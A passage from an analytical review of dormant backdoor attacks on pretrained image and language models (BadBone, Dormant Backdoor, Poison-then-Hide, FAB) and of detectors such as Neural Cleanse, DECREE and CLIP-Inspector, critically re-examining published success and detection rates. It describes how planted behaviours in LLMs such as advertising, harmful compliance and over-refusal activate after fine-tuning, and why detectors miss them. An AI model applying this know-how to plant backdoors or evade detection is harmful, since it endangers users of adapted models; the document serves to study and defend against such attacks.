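| Hibernated Backdoor, CLIP | Aerial images, 45 classes | 91.35% | 2.12% | 2.2% |

On the tissue images, the same attack had a 57.63% success rate before fine-tuning. The model's accuracy was again close to chance, and the success rate varied widely between runs, so this rate is not reliable evidence of an active backdoor, and neither figure can be used to judge dormancy.

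The low rate for Hibernated Backdoor on CLIP is much better evidence that the backdoor was inactive before fine-tuning. The released model could do the task, the target class was available, and the model assigned about as many triggered images to that class as belonged there. But the rate was still only 2.10% after fine-tuning, so the backdoor never activated in this experiment. To demonstrate dormancy convincingly, a model must do the task well and ignore the trigger before adaptation, then respond to the trigger afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues' "sudo" experiment comes closer to this than the image attacks do.

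The more relevant test for *Poison-then-Hide* would use ImageNet, because the released ResNet50 passes for a general ImageNet network and classifies 75.58% of ImageNet images correctly. The test would check whether the trigger changes this network's answers on ImageNet more than it changes a clean network's. In their main results, Jin and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet but measure the trigger's effect only on the user's tasks.

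### How visible is a trigger in an image?

Three common scores compare an image before and after the trigger is added. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends only on the mean squared difference between pixel values, MSE:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and higher values mean a smaller change to the image. Jin and colleagues limit their triggers to changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 levels, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB. Li and colleagues allow changes of up to 10 levels, which guarantees at least 28.1 dB.

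PSNR can misrank triggers by visibility because it averages over the whole image. BadBone's white square covers 10 × 10 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 0.2% of it. On a mid-grey background it would have a PSNR of about 33, better than a pattern that shifts every pixel by 8 levels, even though most people would notice the square first.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images, x and y, by their mean brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σₓᵧ:

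SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. Identical images score 1. SSIM responds to blurring and lost detail in a way that PSNR does not, but the usual score is an average over all windows. BadBone's square overlaps fewer than half a percent of the standard 11 × 11 pixel windows, so the average would stay close to 1.

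LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a trained network and adds up the squared differences between the network's internal features for each. Its weights come from people's judgements of which images look alike, and lower scores mean greater similarity. It usually matches human judgement better than the other two scores, but like them it averages over positions in the picture. For a small patch, a map of where the images differ or a test with human viewers would be more useful than any of these averages. Li and colleagues report none of the three scores. They support their claim that the trigger is invisible with the limit of 10 levels and five pairs of example pictures.

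### Triggers in text

For text, researchers measure whether a trigger looks out of place, since there are no pixels to compare. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) multiplies the length of the trigger by the number of insertions it needs, then divides by the length of the text. By that measure, one strange word in a 230-word film review (0.4%) is much less visible than a 14-word sentence in the same review (6%).

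*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite ranking using the *detection success rate*, the share of triggered texts in which a detector flags the trigger. The detector uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of m words with probability p, the perplexity is p^(−1/m). The detector deletes each word in turn, computes the perplexity of the remaining text, and flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity.

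They also prove why this should work for a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. If T is the text and wⱼ the deleted word, then:

PPL(T without wⱼ) ≤ C · [TF(wⱼ) / p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁)]^(1/(m−1)) · PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

TF(wⱼ) is the word's frequency in the model's training text, p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) is the probability that its two neighbours appear side by side, and C is very close to 1. Deleting a rare word from the middle of a common phrase makes the fraction small, which forces the perplexity down. The effect is slight in long texts. In a 230-word review, making the trigger a thousand times rarer lowers the bound by only about 3%, which may be why ranking the words works better than looking for a large drop.

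On film reviews, the detector found 99.96% of rare-word triggers. On two collections of online comments it found about 70%, because those already contained unusual swear words. It found a whole trigger sentence in only 0.04% of film reviews, but the rule for sentences is stricter. A sentence counts as found only if the detector flags more than half of its words. The detector flags only five words in a 50-word text, so it could never find a 14-word sentence there. A low detection rate on short texts may therefore reflect this rule more than the trigger.

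Sentence triggers have another weakness, which Yang, Lin and colleagues measure with the *false triggered rate*. They insert a fragment S of the trigger into inputs from outside the target class and count how many the model then puts into that class:

FTR(S) = #{yᵢ ≠ c and f(xᵢ + S) = c} / #{yᵢ ≠ c}

A trigger's overall rate is the average over fragments of it that people might plausibly write, and in practice five fragments were used. One trigger was a sentence about seeing a film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. The full sentence worked in 95.97% of reviews, but the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" also worked in 94.41%. A clean model gave the target class for 6.90% of reviews with that fragment, so almost all of the effect came from the backdoor. Ordinary reviewers could therefore set off the backdoor by accident and make the model's owner suspicious.

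How often such accidents happen depends on both the false triggered rate and how often people write the fragment. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures accidents directly by sending 5,000 ordinary requests to language models with a backdoor in their use of tools. One-word triggers led to false activations in 0.8% to 1.2% of requests, and two-word triggers in 0.2% to 0.3%. Even at 0.2%, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would have about 2,000 false activations.

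## How reliably does adaptation activate a dormant backdoor?

Published activation rates range from over 99% to almost zero. The highest rates come from tests where the user's data and training resembled what the provider had prepared for. When researchers changed the user's task, training method or settings, some backdoors still activated almost every time and others almost never did.

### Near-certain activation in image models

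BadBone's success rate of 98.66% on CIFAR-10 was typical of its main tests. When Yang and colleagues used prompt learning to adapt a backdoored ResNet50 to two other tasks, the attack succeeded 99.19% of the time on house numbers and 96.92% on satellite images. Clean ResNet50s adapted the same way scored 22.96% and 10.68%, so the backdoor accounts for most of the effect. The attack also worked on ResNeXt, a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, with a success rate of 92.47%, compared with 4.55% for the clean version.

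The success rate also stayed high when the provider prepared a ResNet18 with STL-10 and the user had CIFAR-10, a different collection of everyday photographs. Yang and colleagues report 97.64%, the same figure they give for the ResNet18 prepared with CIFAR-10, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

The version of BadBone designed to cause any wrong answer was less effective after the change of data. When the provider used CIFAR-10, the trigger raised the error rate from 13.86% to 92.38%, an increase of about 79 percentage points. When the provider used STL-10, the trigger raised it from 53.42% to 74.74%, an increase of about 21 points.

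The 79.26% success rate when the provider's data were photographs of faces is harder to interpret, because the adapted model classified only 11.50% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. With ten classes, a model that inaccurate may be assigning most images to the same class. If that is the target class, the attack success rate will be high even if the trigger has no effect. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this model chose the target class without the trigger, so the 79.26% is weak evidence that the backdoor transferred.

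Li and colleagues report even higher rates for Dormant Backdoor, which they planted in CLIP using ImageNet. After fine-tuning with LoRA on 16 labelled pictures per class, the attack success rate rose from below 1% to between 99.16% and 99.67% on all five photo collections. Accuracy on images without the trigger was never more than two points below that of a clean model. The same fine-tuning could erase an ordinary backdoor. On Caltech101, a collection of object photos, it reduced the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 91.16% to 4.49%.

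In a second experiment, Li and colleagues split each collection's classes into two halves, one for the provider and one for the user. Success rates after fine-tuning were again above 99%. The researchers don't say which half contained the target class. If it was the user's half, the provider had to target a class without any pictures of it.

They also varied the user's training on Caltech101, one setting at a time. The success rate after adaptation was lowest with prompt learning, at 94.14%, and full fine-tuning gave 96.50%. Learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, gave between 95.72% and 99.52% when they differed by a factor of 100. The backdoor seems very robust in these tests, but the provider and the user probably had pictures from the same collection, because the figures for the default settings match those of the half-and-half experiment. It is unclear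 whether the backdoor would be as robust if the provider had only ImageNet.

### Mixed results in language models

FAB, the attack on language models whose main form needs no trigger, activates less reliably. Gloaguen and colleagues planted an advertising behaviour in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, which mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. The share rose to 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics, 47.2% after programming tasks and 43.8% after medical questions, but only 0.6% after the Alpaca dataset. In a separate experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model specialised in Galician reached 92.3% after medical questions and 7.7% after programming tasks.

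Fine-tuning on Alpaca did activate another planted behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. The smallest Llama chat model complied with 51.5% of them after this training, compared with 10.6% for a clean copy trained the same way. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the figures were 93.0% and 19.8%. Refusing harmless requests was the hardest behaviour to activate. In a Llama model of the same size, refusals rose to 25.2% after fine-tuning on mathematics but stayed at 0.7% after fine-tuning on programming tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues note that most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer questions, which works against a planted tendency to refuse them.

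They also tested how the user's training choices affect the advertising behaviour. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned McDonald's, averaged over five runs with the smallest Llama model. AdamW, Adafactor and SGD are optimizers, the rules that turn training errors into changes in the weights. A warm-up starts training with very small steps.

| User's choice | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
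|---|---|---|---|
| Default: full fine-tuning with AdamW, 2,000 steps | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| SGD | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Warm-up, then cosine decay | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
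| Warm-up, then linear decay | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |

Gloaguen and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the attack "displays strong robustness to varying user finetuning choices", which they say include LoRA and the learning rate. In the 27 results with non-default settings, the rate of the backdoored behaviour is above 10% in only six, between 2% and 10% in ten, and below 2% in eleven. Doubling the learning rate reduced the rate after finetuning on medical questions from 43.6% to 0.6%. They also left Alpaca out of this test because finetuning on it had not activated the behaviour earlier.

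The evidence does support the weaker claim that adaptation can partly activate the planted behaviour. Clean models almost never mention McDonald's, so even a rate of 3% shows some activation. The default settings are close to those of a popular training library, so many users would probably train with similar ones. Gloaguen and colleagues also argue that an attacker only needs a fair share of users' training to activate the behaviour. This is plausible for a model with thousands of users, but any one user's risk depends heavily on how that user trains.

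The planted behaviour also appeared after two other kinds of training. It appeared in 6.7% to 17.0% of answers after distillation, in which the user trains the model to imitate another one, and in 12.0% after preference training, in which the user shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points for the 17.0% figure.

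The two-condition variant with the keyword "sudo" activated at least as well as the main form on all three datasets. Programming tasks produced its highest activation rate, 68.1%, but the main form's lowest, 11.3%. So a dataset that hardly activates one planted behaviour can strongly activate a similar one. Gloaguen and colleagues did not repeat the tests of LoRA, learning rates and optimizers for this variant.

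### Earlier attacks under full fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* contains the main test of earlier dormant backdoors by people who did not design them. Jin and colleagues implanted four earlier attacks and their own in image models, retrained every layer on clean data, and measured the attack success rate. Their own attack and three of the earlier ones are meant to make the model predict a target class.

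| Attack | House numbers, ResNet18 | Aerial images, ResNet50 | Aerial images, CLIP | Tissue images, ResNet50 | Tissue images, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | Not reported | 2.26% | 1.88% | 50.66% | 49.39% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 53.81% | 12.30% | 2.10% | 97.33% | 53.10% |
| FAB, adapted to images | 52.33% | 22.40% | 2.01% | 97.42% | 59.88% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 54.10% | 87.05% | 60.41% | 97.78% | 73.30% |
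| Useless trigger, approximately | 10% | 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The latent backdoor did no better than a useless trigger in any of these tests, as expected for an attack that depends on frozen layers. The fourth earlier attack, NeuBA, is designed to cause any wrong answer. On aerial images with ResNet50, the fine-tuned model misclassified 7.46% of triggered images, about the same as its 7.43% error rate on ordinary images.

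Jin and colleagues put the average advantage of their attack, Poison-then-Hide, at 64%. The advantage varied a lot, and Hibernated Backdoor and FAB did about as well on house numbers and on tissue images with ResNet50. The house-number result is also better evidence for Hibernated Backdoor than for the newer Poison-then-Hide. Before fine-tuning, the model with Hibernated Backdoor already classified 70.02% of the digits correctly, and its attack success rate was 11.65%, close to chance, so the trigger had little effect on a model that could do the task. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 53.81%. The released Poison-then-Hide model classified only 4.73% of digits correctly, so its low attack success rate before fine-tuning doesn't show that the backdoor was dormant.

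The comparison is less fair to FAB, which was designed for language models. The image version was already active before fine-tuning, with success rates above 97% on house numbers and aerial images, so its low rates after fine-tuning may reflect a poor fit between the method and image classifiers. Jin and colleagues did not test Dormant Backdoor or BadBone, and the designers of those two attacks reported the near-perfect rates themselves.

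Poison-then-Hide worked better than the earlier attacks when the provider and the user had different collections of aerial images. Its flip rate was 87.46% with ResNet50, 48.91% with CLIP and 39.74% with DINOv2, another general-purpose image network. No earlier attack with a target class exceeded 17.93% in these tests.

The backdoor activated much less reliably when Jin and colleagues changed the style of the images. They prepared it with photographs of house numbers, and the flip rate was 45.22% when the user also fine-tuned and tested on house numbers. The rate fell to 1.07% when they tested the same models on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and to 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on MNIST as well, although the model then classified 99.39% of digits correctly. The ten classes were the same throughout, so a provider who correctly guesses the user's classes can still fail if the images look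 different enough.

### What activation depends on

The amount of clean data seems to matter less than its content. In another test with house numbers, the user had about 201 times as much data as the provider, and the attack success rate was still 55.29%, similar to the rates with smaller ratios. But when the user's aerial images included three quarters of the pictures that the provider had altered, with their correct labels and without the trigger, the rate fell from 99.65% to 7.22%, and it fell to zero when they included all of them. Few users would have those exact pictures, but the result is consistent with FAB's failure on Alpaca, where the user's data also contradicted what the provider had planted.

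There is no general rule about which adaptation method is safer. Researchers have tested three attacks with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and each attack showed a different pattern.

| Attack | Model and user's data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant Backdoor | CLIP, pictures of objects | 96.50% | 99.52% |
| FAB | Llama, medical questions | 43.6% | 8.8% |
| Poison-then-Hide | ResNet18, house numbers | 54.10% | 54.98% (one run) |

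The results for CLIP under full fine-tuning also seem to conflict. Li and colleagues report 96.50%, but in Jin and colleagues' tests on aerial images, Poison-then-Hide reached 60.41% and the earlier attacks with a target class did no better than chance. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack because fine-tuning changes its internal features more than it changes ResNet50's. Differences in the user's data may also explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues' user had 16 pictures per class of ordinary objects, whereas Jin and colleagues drew on a training set of 18,944 aerial images, which look much less like the photographs CLIP already handles well. Nobody has run both attacks on the same data, so it is unknown how much the data matters.

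Activation also depends on how far training moves the weights. FAB's advertising behaviour was strongest at the default learning rate and much weaker at higher and lower rates. Very small changes may be too little to activate the behaviour, and larger ones may overwrite it. SGD usually moves a language model's weights much less than AdamW does at the same learning rate, which may be why it gave only 0.4%. In Li and colleagues' tests on CLIP, SGD gave 100%, so the optimizer alone doesn't determine the outcome.

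Jin and colleagues prove a condition under which activation is certain. Suppose the provider fine-tunes a test copy of the model, and the user later fine-tunes the released version. Let d₀ be the distance between the two sets of weights at the start and d_T the distance after T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. If the gradients of the two training runs differ by at most ρ at any given weights, and L limits how quickly the user's gradient changes as the weights move, then:

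d_T ≤ (1 + ηL)^T · d₀ + (ρ/L) · ((1 + ηL)^T − 1)

Now take an input with the trigger, and let κ be the target class's lead over the next-highest class in the provider's test copy. If C limits how quickly the class scores change as the weights move, the user's model will also choose the target class whenever:

κ > √2 · C · [(1 + ηL)^T · d₀ + (ρ/L) · ((1 + ηL)^T − 1)]

The formula specifies how closely the provider must anticipate the user's training. A poor guess about the user's data increases ρ, and different starting weights increase d₀, either of which makes the guarantee's condition harder to meet. The bound also grows very fast with the number of steps. If ηL is 0.01, the factor (1 + ηL)^T is about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000, so the condition is unlikely to hold for long training runs even when the backdoor does activate. Jin and colleagues say that their theorems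 do not explain why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor, and that the experiments remain the main evidence.

BadBone also relies on the user following the provider's recommended class mapping. A different mapping could turn the attacker's target into another class, or leave out the original class that the backdoor uses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may then work less well, but argue that users without much expertise will probably follow the recommendation. They report no test of other mappings. Testing randomly chosen ones would show how much the 97% to 99% success rates depend on the recommended mapping.

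### Cases outside the laboratory

Help Net Security says researchers have no record of the BadBone attack in deployed systems. The papers on FAB, Dormant Backdoor and Poison-then-Hide don't describe any real cases either. Gloaguen and colleagues call their three planted behaviours mostly proofs of concept that do little harm in their current form.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack, because a company whose image classifier occasionally makes a strange mistake has little reason to suspect a trigger. It has even less reason to trace the mistake to a backbone that passed testing before adaptation.

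Even if someone released such a model, the published rates would be a poor guide to how often its backdoor would activate. In all of these experiments, the researchers who planted the backdoor also chose the user's data and most of the training settings. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models with up to about three billion parameters, because their method takes a lot of computing power. Estimating the risk in practice would require tests on larger models, with data and settings sampled from those real users choose.

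## Why do detectors miss backdoors in image models?

A detector can miss a dormant backdoor because the backdoor leaves little or nothing to find. It can also miss a fully active backdoor if it searches for the wrong kind of trace. In many tests by the designers of dormant image backdoors, the detector examined a model that had already been adapted, so the trigger alone could activate the backdoor. Dormancy can't explain a detector's failure in those tests, though the designers usually attribute failures to it.

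### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score each model and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The *true alarm rate* is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean models that it flags. Lowering the threshold either raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two backdoored models score 1.4 and 3.0, and two clean ones score 1.3 and 1.6. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the true alarm rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is zero. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*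 (2021) reports AUC because the choice of threshold is, in its words, "somewhat arbitrary".

Researchers cannot calculate a detector's false alarm rate or AUC without testing it on clean models. If they test ten clean models and get no false alarms, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 26%.

### Trigger inversion

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known detector for image models, is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. A small patch can move any picture into the target class, whereas moving every picture into an ordinary class takes a much larger change.

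Neural Cleanse takes each class c in turn and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with m = 1 takes its colour from the pattern, and a pixel with m = 0 keeps its own. Using a set of clean pictures, the search minimises:

loss(f(x′), c) + λ · Σm

The first term is small when the model f classifies the altered pictures as c, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. The search produces one candidate trigger per class, and the candidate's size is the sum of its mask values.

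The final step is to look for a class with an unusually small candidate. Suppose a model has ten classes and the sizes are 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 4.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5, 5.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2.5. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

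index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class scores 79.5 / 3.71, or about 21, far above the threshold of 2. The class with a size of 95 scores only 1.2. Neural Cleanse ignores candidates that are unusually large.

The index depends on the clean classes as well as the target class. If the other nine sizes were 32, 62, 77, 92, 107, 122, 137, 152 and 182, the median would still be 99.5, but the MAD would be 37.5. The candidate of size 20 would then score 1.4, and the model would pass even though the search had found a very small trigger.

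Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that a class has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that figure applies to one class at a time. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would be small enough to score above 2, so a clean model with ten classes would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.

In its original tests, Neural Cleanse distinguished all six backdoored models from their clean counterparts. The backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean ones stayed below 2. In a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, however, it flagged 23 classes that were not the target along with the one that was. The trigger for four of the six backdoors was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image.

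The method works best when the backdoor has a single target class, and its trigger covers a small area and works on pictures of every other class. The backdoor must also be active, or nearly active, in the model being tested.

Some backbones have no classes for a detector to go through because they consist only of an encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. DECREE, the detector in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), searches for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different clean pictures nearly identical. The tester needs a small part of the encoder's original training data, or a separate collection of pictures. DECREE assumes that the attacker has linked the trigger to one target embedding. The version that Jin and colleagues used flags an encoder if a pattern covering less than 10% of the picture can make the embeddings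 nearly identical.

### Neurons, example models and inputs

ABS examines a network's individual neurons. It runs a few clean images through the model, sets one neuron's activation to a range of values and records how the class scores change. A neuron is suspect if raising its activation pushes very different images towards the same class. ABS then searches for an input pattern that activates the suspect neuron and checks whether the pattern works as a trigger. This approach suits backdoors that depend on one or a few neurons, but it can miss backdoors that depend on many.

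MNTD learns the difference between clean and backdoored models from examples. To test BadBone, Yang and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored models on CIFAR-10, using various triggers, and trained 50 classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Each classifier scores the suspect model, and a score above zero counts as a vote that it has a backdoor. MNTD doesn't need to find the trigger, but it can misclassify a suspect model that differs from the examples in other ways, such as its architecture.

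STRIP and DeDe test inputs, so their alarm rates are per picture rather than per model. STRIP blends an incoming picture with several clean ones and has the model classify each mixture. For an ordinary picture, the predictions vary from one mixture to the next. If the picture has a strong trigger, the model assigns most mixtures to the target class. STRIP computes the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ for each mixture, where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i, and rejects inputs whose average entropy is unusually low. The test works only if the backdoor is active and the trigger survives the blending.

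DeDe trains a decoder on clean pictures to reconstruct each picture from its embedding. It rejects an input if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. This relies on a trigger changing the embedding so much that it no longer matches the rest of the picture.

### Tests on dormant backdoors

The clearest evidence that dormancy can defeat a detector comes from backdoors that quantization activates. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports running Neural Cleanse on the same backdoors before and after quantization. The anomaly index was mostly below 2 while the backdoors were dormant, but after quantization it was above 2 for four combinations of network and dataset, including ResNet50 with CIFAR-10. The paper also calls Neural Cleanse unstable, because it needs careful tuning for each dataset, network and trigger.

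*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors activated by other forms of compression. The detector's AUC exceeded 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings, and it failed to identify the attacker's target class.

Neural Cleanse may still find traces of a dormant backdoor, because its search uses the model's class scores as well as its final decisions. If the trigger already raised the target class's score, a search could start from the trigger and reach that class with only a small extra change.

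Li and colleagues report that Dormant Backdoor passed all seven defences they tried: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, GangSweep, two versions of the TND detector, CBD and CleanCLIP. They argue that existing defences assume a backdoor is "already active and searchable before finetuning". Their explanation is plausible if they tested the released models, in which the trigger worked less than 1% of the time, but they don't say plainly which models they tested. They give only a pass or fail for each defence, without scores, the number of models or results for clean models. It is also unclear what passing means for CBD, which tries to train a clean model from poisoned data, or for CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes a model to weaken a backdoor.

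Results for BadCLIP, another attack in the same comparison, weaken the argument. BadCLIP attacks CLIP with a faint trigger that covers the whole picture. It was active before fine-tuning, with success rates above 98%, yet four of the seven defences missed it, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Those two might therefore have missed Dormant Backdoor even if it had been active. Dormancy is a more convincing explanation for why GangSweep, CleanCLIP and the version of TND that uses a small amount of data caught BadCLIP but missed Dormant Backdoor.

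Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE on ten clean ResNet50s, on five released models with Poison-then-Hide backdoors, and on five more after fine-tuning on aerial images. Neither detector flagged any of the clean or released models. The released models' backdoors were supposed to be dormant, which could explain why the detectors missed them. But those models could not yet classify aerial images, and searching for triggers among classes a model has not learned may find nothing useful, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

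### BadBone after prompt learning

Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on six backdoored models, all adapted to CIFAR-10 by prompt learning. Three had a backdoor with one target class, and three had a backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer. ABS found no backdoor in any of the six, and all six scored below Neural Cleanse's detection threshold of 2.

| Network | Attacker's aim | Neural Cleanse index | MNTD classifiers that flagged the model |
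|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | One target class | 1.13 | 2% |
| ResNet18 | Any wrong answer | 1.28 | 6% |
| ResNet50 | One target class | 1.37 | 2% |
| ResNet50 | Any wrong answer | 1.37 | 40% |
| BiT-M-RN50 | One target class | 1.03 | 98% |
| BiT-M-RN50 | Any wrong answer | 1.45 | 100% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the misses to dormancy, but this does not explain why Neural Cleanse missed backdoors with the learned prompts in place. Only the trigger was then missing, as with an ordinary backdoor, and Neural Cleanse is designed to find triggers. Dormancy also cannot explain why MNTD flagged the BiT-M-RN50 models but not the ResNet18 models, since all six backdoors had the same two conditions.

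The three models with the "any wrong answer" backdoor were a poor test of Neural Cleanse. The attack was designed to move each triggered picture to the next class in the list, for example from class 2 to class 3. Because no single class attracts all the triggered pictures, Neural Cleanse would probably miss such a backdoor even if it had never been dormant.

The other three misses are more surprising. BadBone's white square is much like the triggers in the original tests of Neural Cleanse, but it covers only 100 pixels. Wang and colleagues detected a square of 576 pixels in pictures of the same size, and a smaller trigger should be easier to single out, provided the search finds it.

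*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two weaknesses that could explain these misses. Neural Cleanse sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution and misses even the patch triggers it was built to find. It can also find highly successful triggers for clean classes. On CIFAR-10, one of these looked like an aeroplane, so the model naturally classified it as one. If several clean classes also have small candidate triggers, the target class no longer stands out, as in the example where the index fell from 21 to 1.4. This might be especially common after prompt learning, which steers a frozen network by changing the picture, but nobody has tested that.

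Yang and colleagues could narrow down the cause by publishing the size and success rate of the candidate trigger for each class. A large candidate for the target class would mean that the search had missed the shortcut, and small candidates for many classes would mean that it had found shortcuts throughout. They could also plant an ordinary backdoor with the same white square in the same networks, adapt them in the same way, and run the detectors again. If Neural Cleanse missed that backdoor too, its failure on BadBone would have little to do with BadBone's design.

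The experiment also lacks clean models for comparison. A clean CIFAR-10 model in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had a maximum index of 1.32, within BadBone's range of 1.03 to 1.45. That model had not gone through prompt learning, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no threshold on the index would have separated BadBone from clean models.

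Testing clean models matters even more for interpreting MNTD's results, because each percentage describes a single model. The classifiers may have recognised the backdoor in the BiT-M-RN50 models, or they may have reacted to some difference between that network and their training examples, in which case they would flag a clean BiT-M-RN50 too. Yang and colleagues do not report testing a clean one.

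ABS has a similar problem. Its public version supports only CIFAR-10, for which it supplies 50 images. BadBone's models classify CIFAR-10 images, but they are ImageNet networks with a learned border around each image. Unless ABS can find some backdoor in such a model, its six misses don't show whether BadBone is hard to detect or ABS doesn't work on this kind of model.

### Poison-then-Hide after fine-tuning

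In the fine-tuned ResNet50s with Poison-then-Hide backdoors, the trigger worked on 87% of aerial images. DECREE flagged none of the five models, and Neural Cleanse flagged one. Neural Cleanse seems to have flagged that one by chance, because the real target class, number 28, was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. The backdoors were active, so dormancy cannot explain these failures.

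The trigger's shape probably explains why Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor. The trigger changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 levels, but it can cover the whole picture. Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by adding up the mask values, and changing a pixel by 8 levels takes a mask value of at least 8/255. If the trigger changes all 50,176 pixels by 8 levels, its size is at least 1,574, compared with 100 for BadBone's white square. The search therefore favours a few pixels with extreme values over a faint pattern across the whole picture.

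*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation and tests it on 50 CLIP models. Forty had backdoors, none of them dormant. The backdoors came from BadCLIP and three other attacks: a visible overlay (Blended), slight warping (WaNet) and a faint pattern on a small share of the pixels (SIBA). Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. It identified the right target class in only 4 of the 40 backdoored models, including 1 of the 10 with BadCLIP.

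Jin and colleagues also changed the method by keeping λ fixed, which may have affected the result. Wang and colleagues adjust λ until the pattern works on almost every picture. With a fixed λ, the search can return a small pattern that doesn't work as a trigger, which could make a clean class look suspicious.

DeDe's filter rejected most pictures, with or without a trigger. This reduced the attack success rate from 87.05% to 17.68% on ResNet50 and from 53.42% to 6.97% on CLIP, but it doesn't show that DeDe can tell triggered pictures from clean ones.

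| Network | Clean pictures that DeDe kept | Triggered pictures that DeDe kept (estimate) | Attack success among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.2% | 18.5% | 95.6% |
| CLIP | 11.1% | 10.6% | 66.0% |

Each estimate in the third column is the success rate after filtering divided by the success rate among the kept pictures. DeDe kept nearly the same share of triggered pictures as clean ones, which fits Jin and colleagues' description of its AUC as near random. A service using this filter would reject four out of five legitimate pictures and still misclassify nearly all the triggered ones that got through.

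### Why CLIP-Inspector succeeded

CLIP-Inspector also uses trigger inversion, but it searches for faint patterns across the whole picture. Jindal and colleagues designed it for companies that send their data to an outside provider and get back a CLIP model adapted by prompt learning. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names. In the kind of prompt learning they studied, both encoders stay frozen, and a small added network adjusts the text for each picture. A malicious provider can put the backdoor in that network, and a detector that examines only the encoders will miss it.

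For each candidate class c, CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern δ that changes each colour value by at most 4 out of 255 levels. If l_c(x) is the model's score for class c on picture x, the search maximises the average of:

l_c(x + δ) − max_{k≠c} l_k(x + δ)

This is the lead of class c over its strongest competitor. The search runs once through about 1,000 unlabelled pictures that belong to none of the candidate classes. CLIP-Inspector then measures how often the pattern works on other pictures and how easily the search found it:

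S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

The two z values are the class's success rate and its average loss during the search, each measured in standard deviations from the mean across all classes. A target class should have a high success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector standardises S(c) across the classes the same way and flags the model if the highest value is at least 2.

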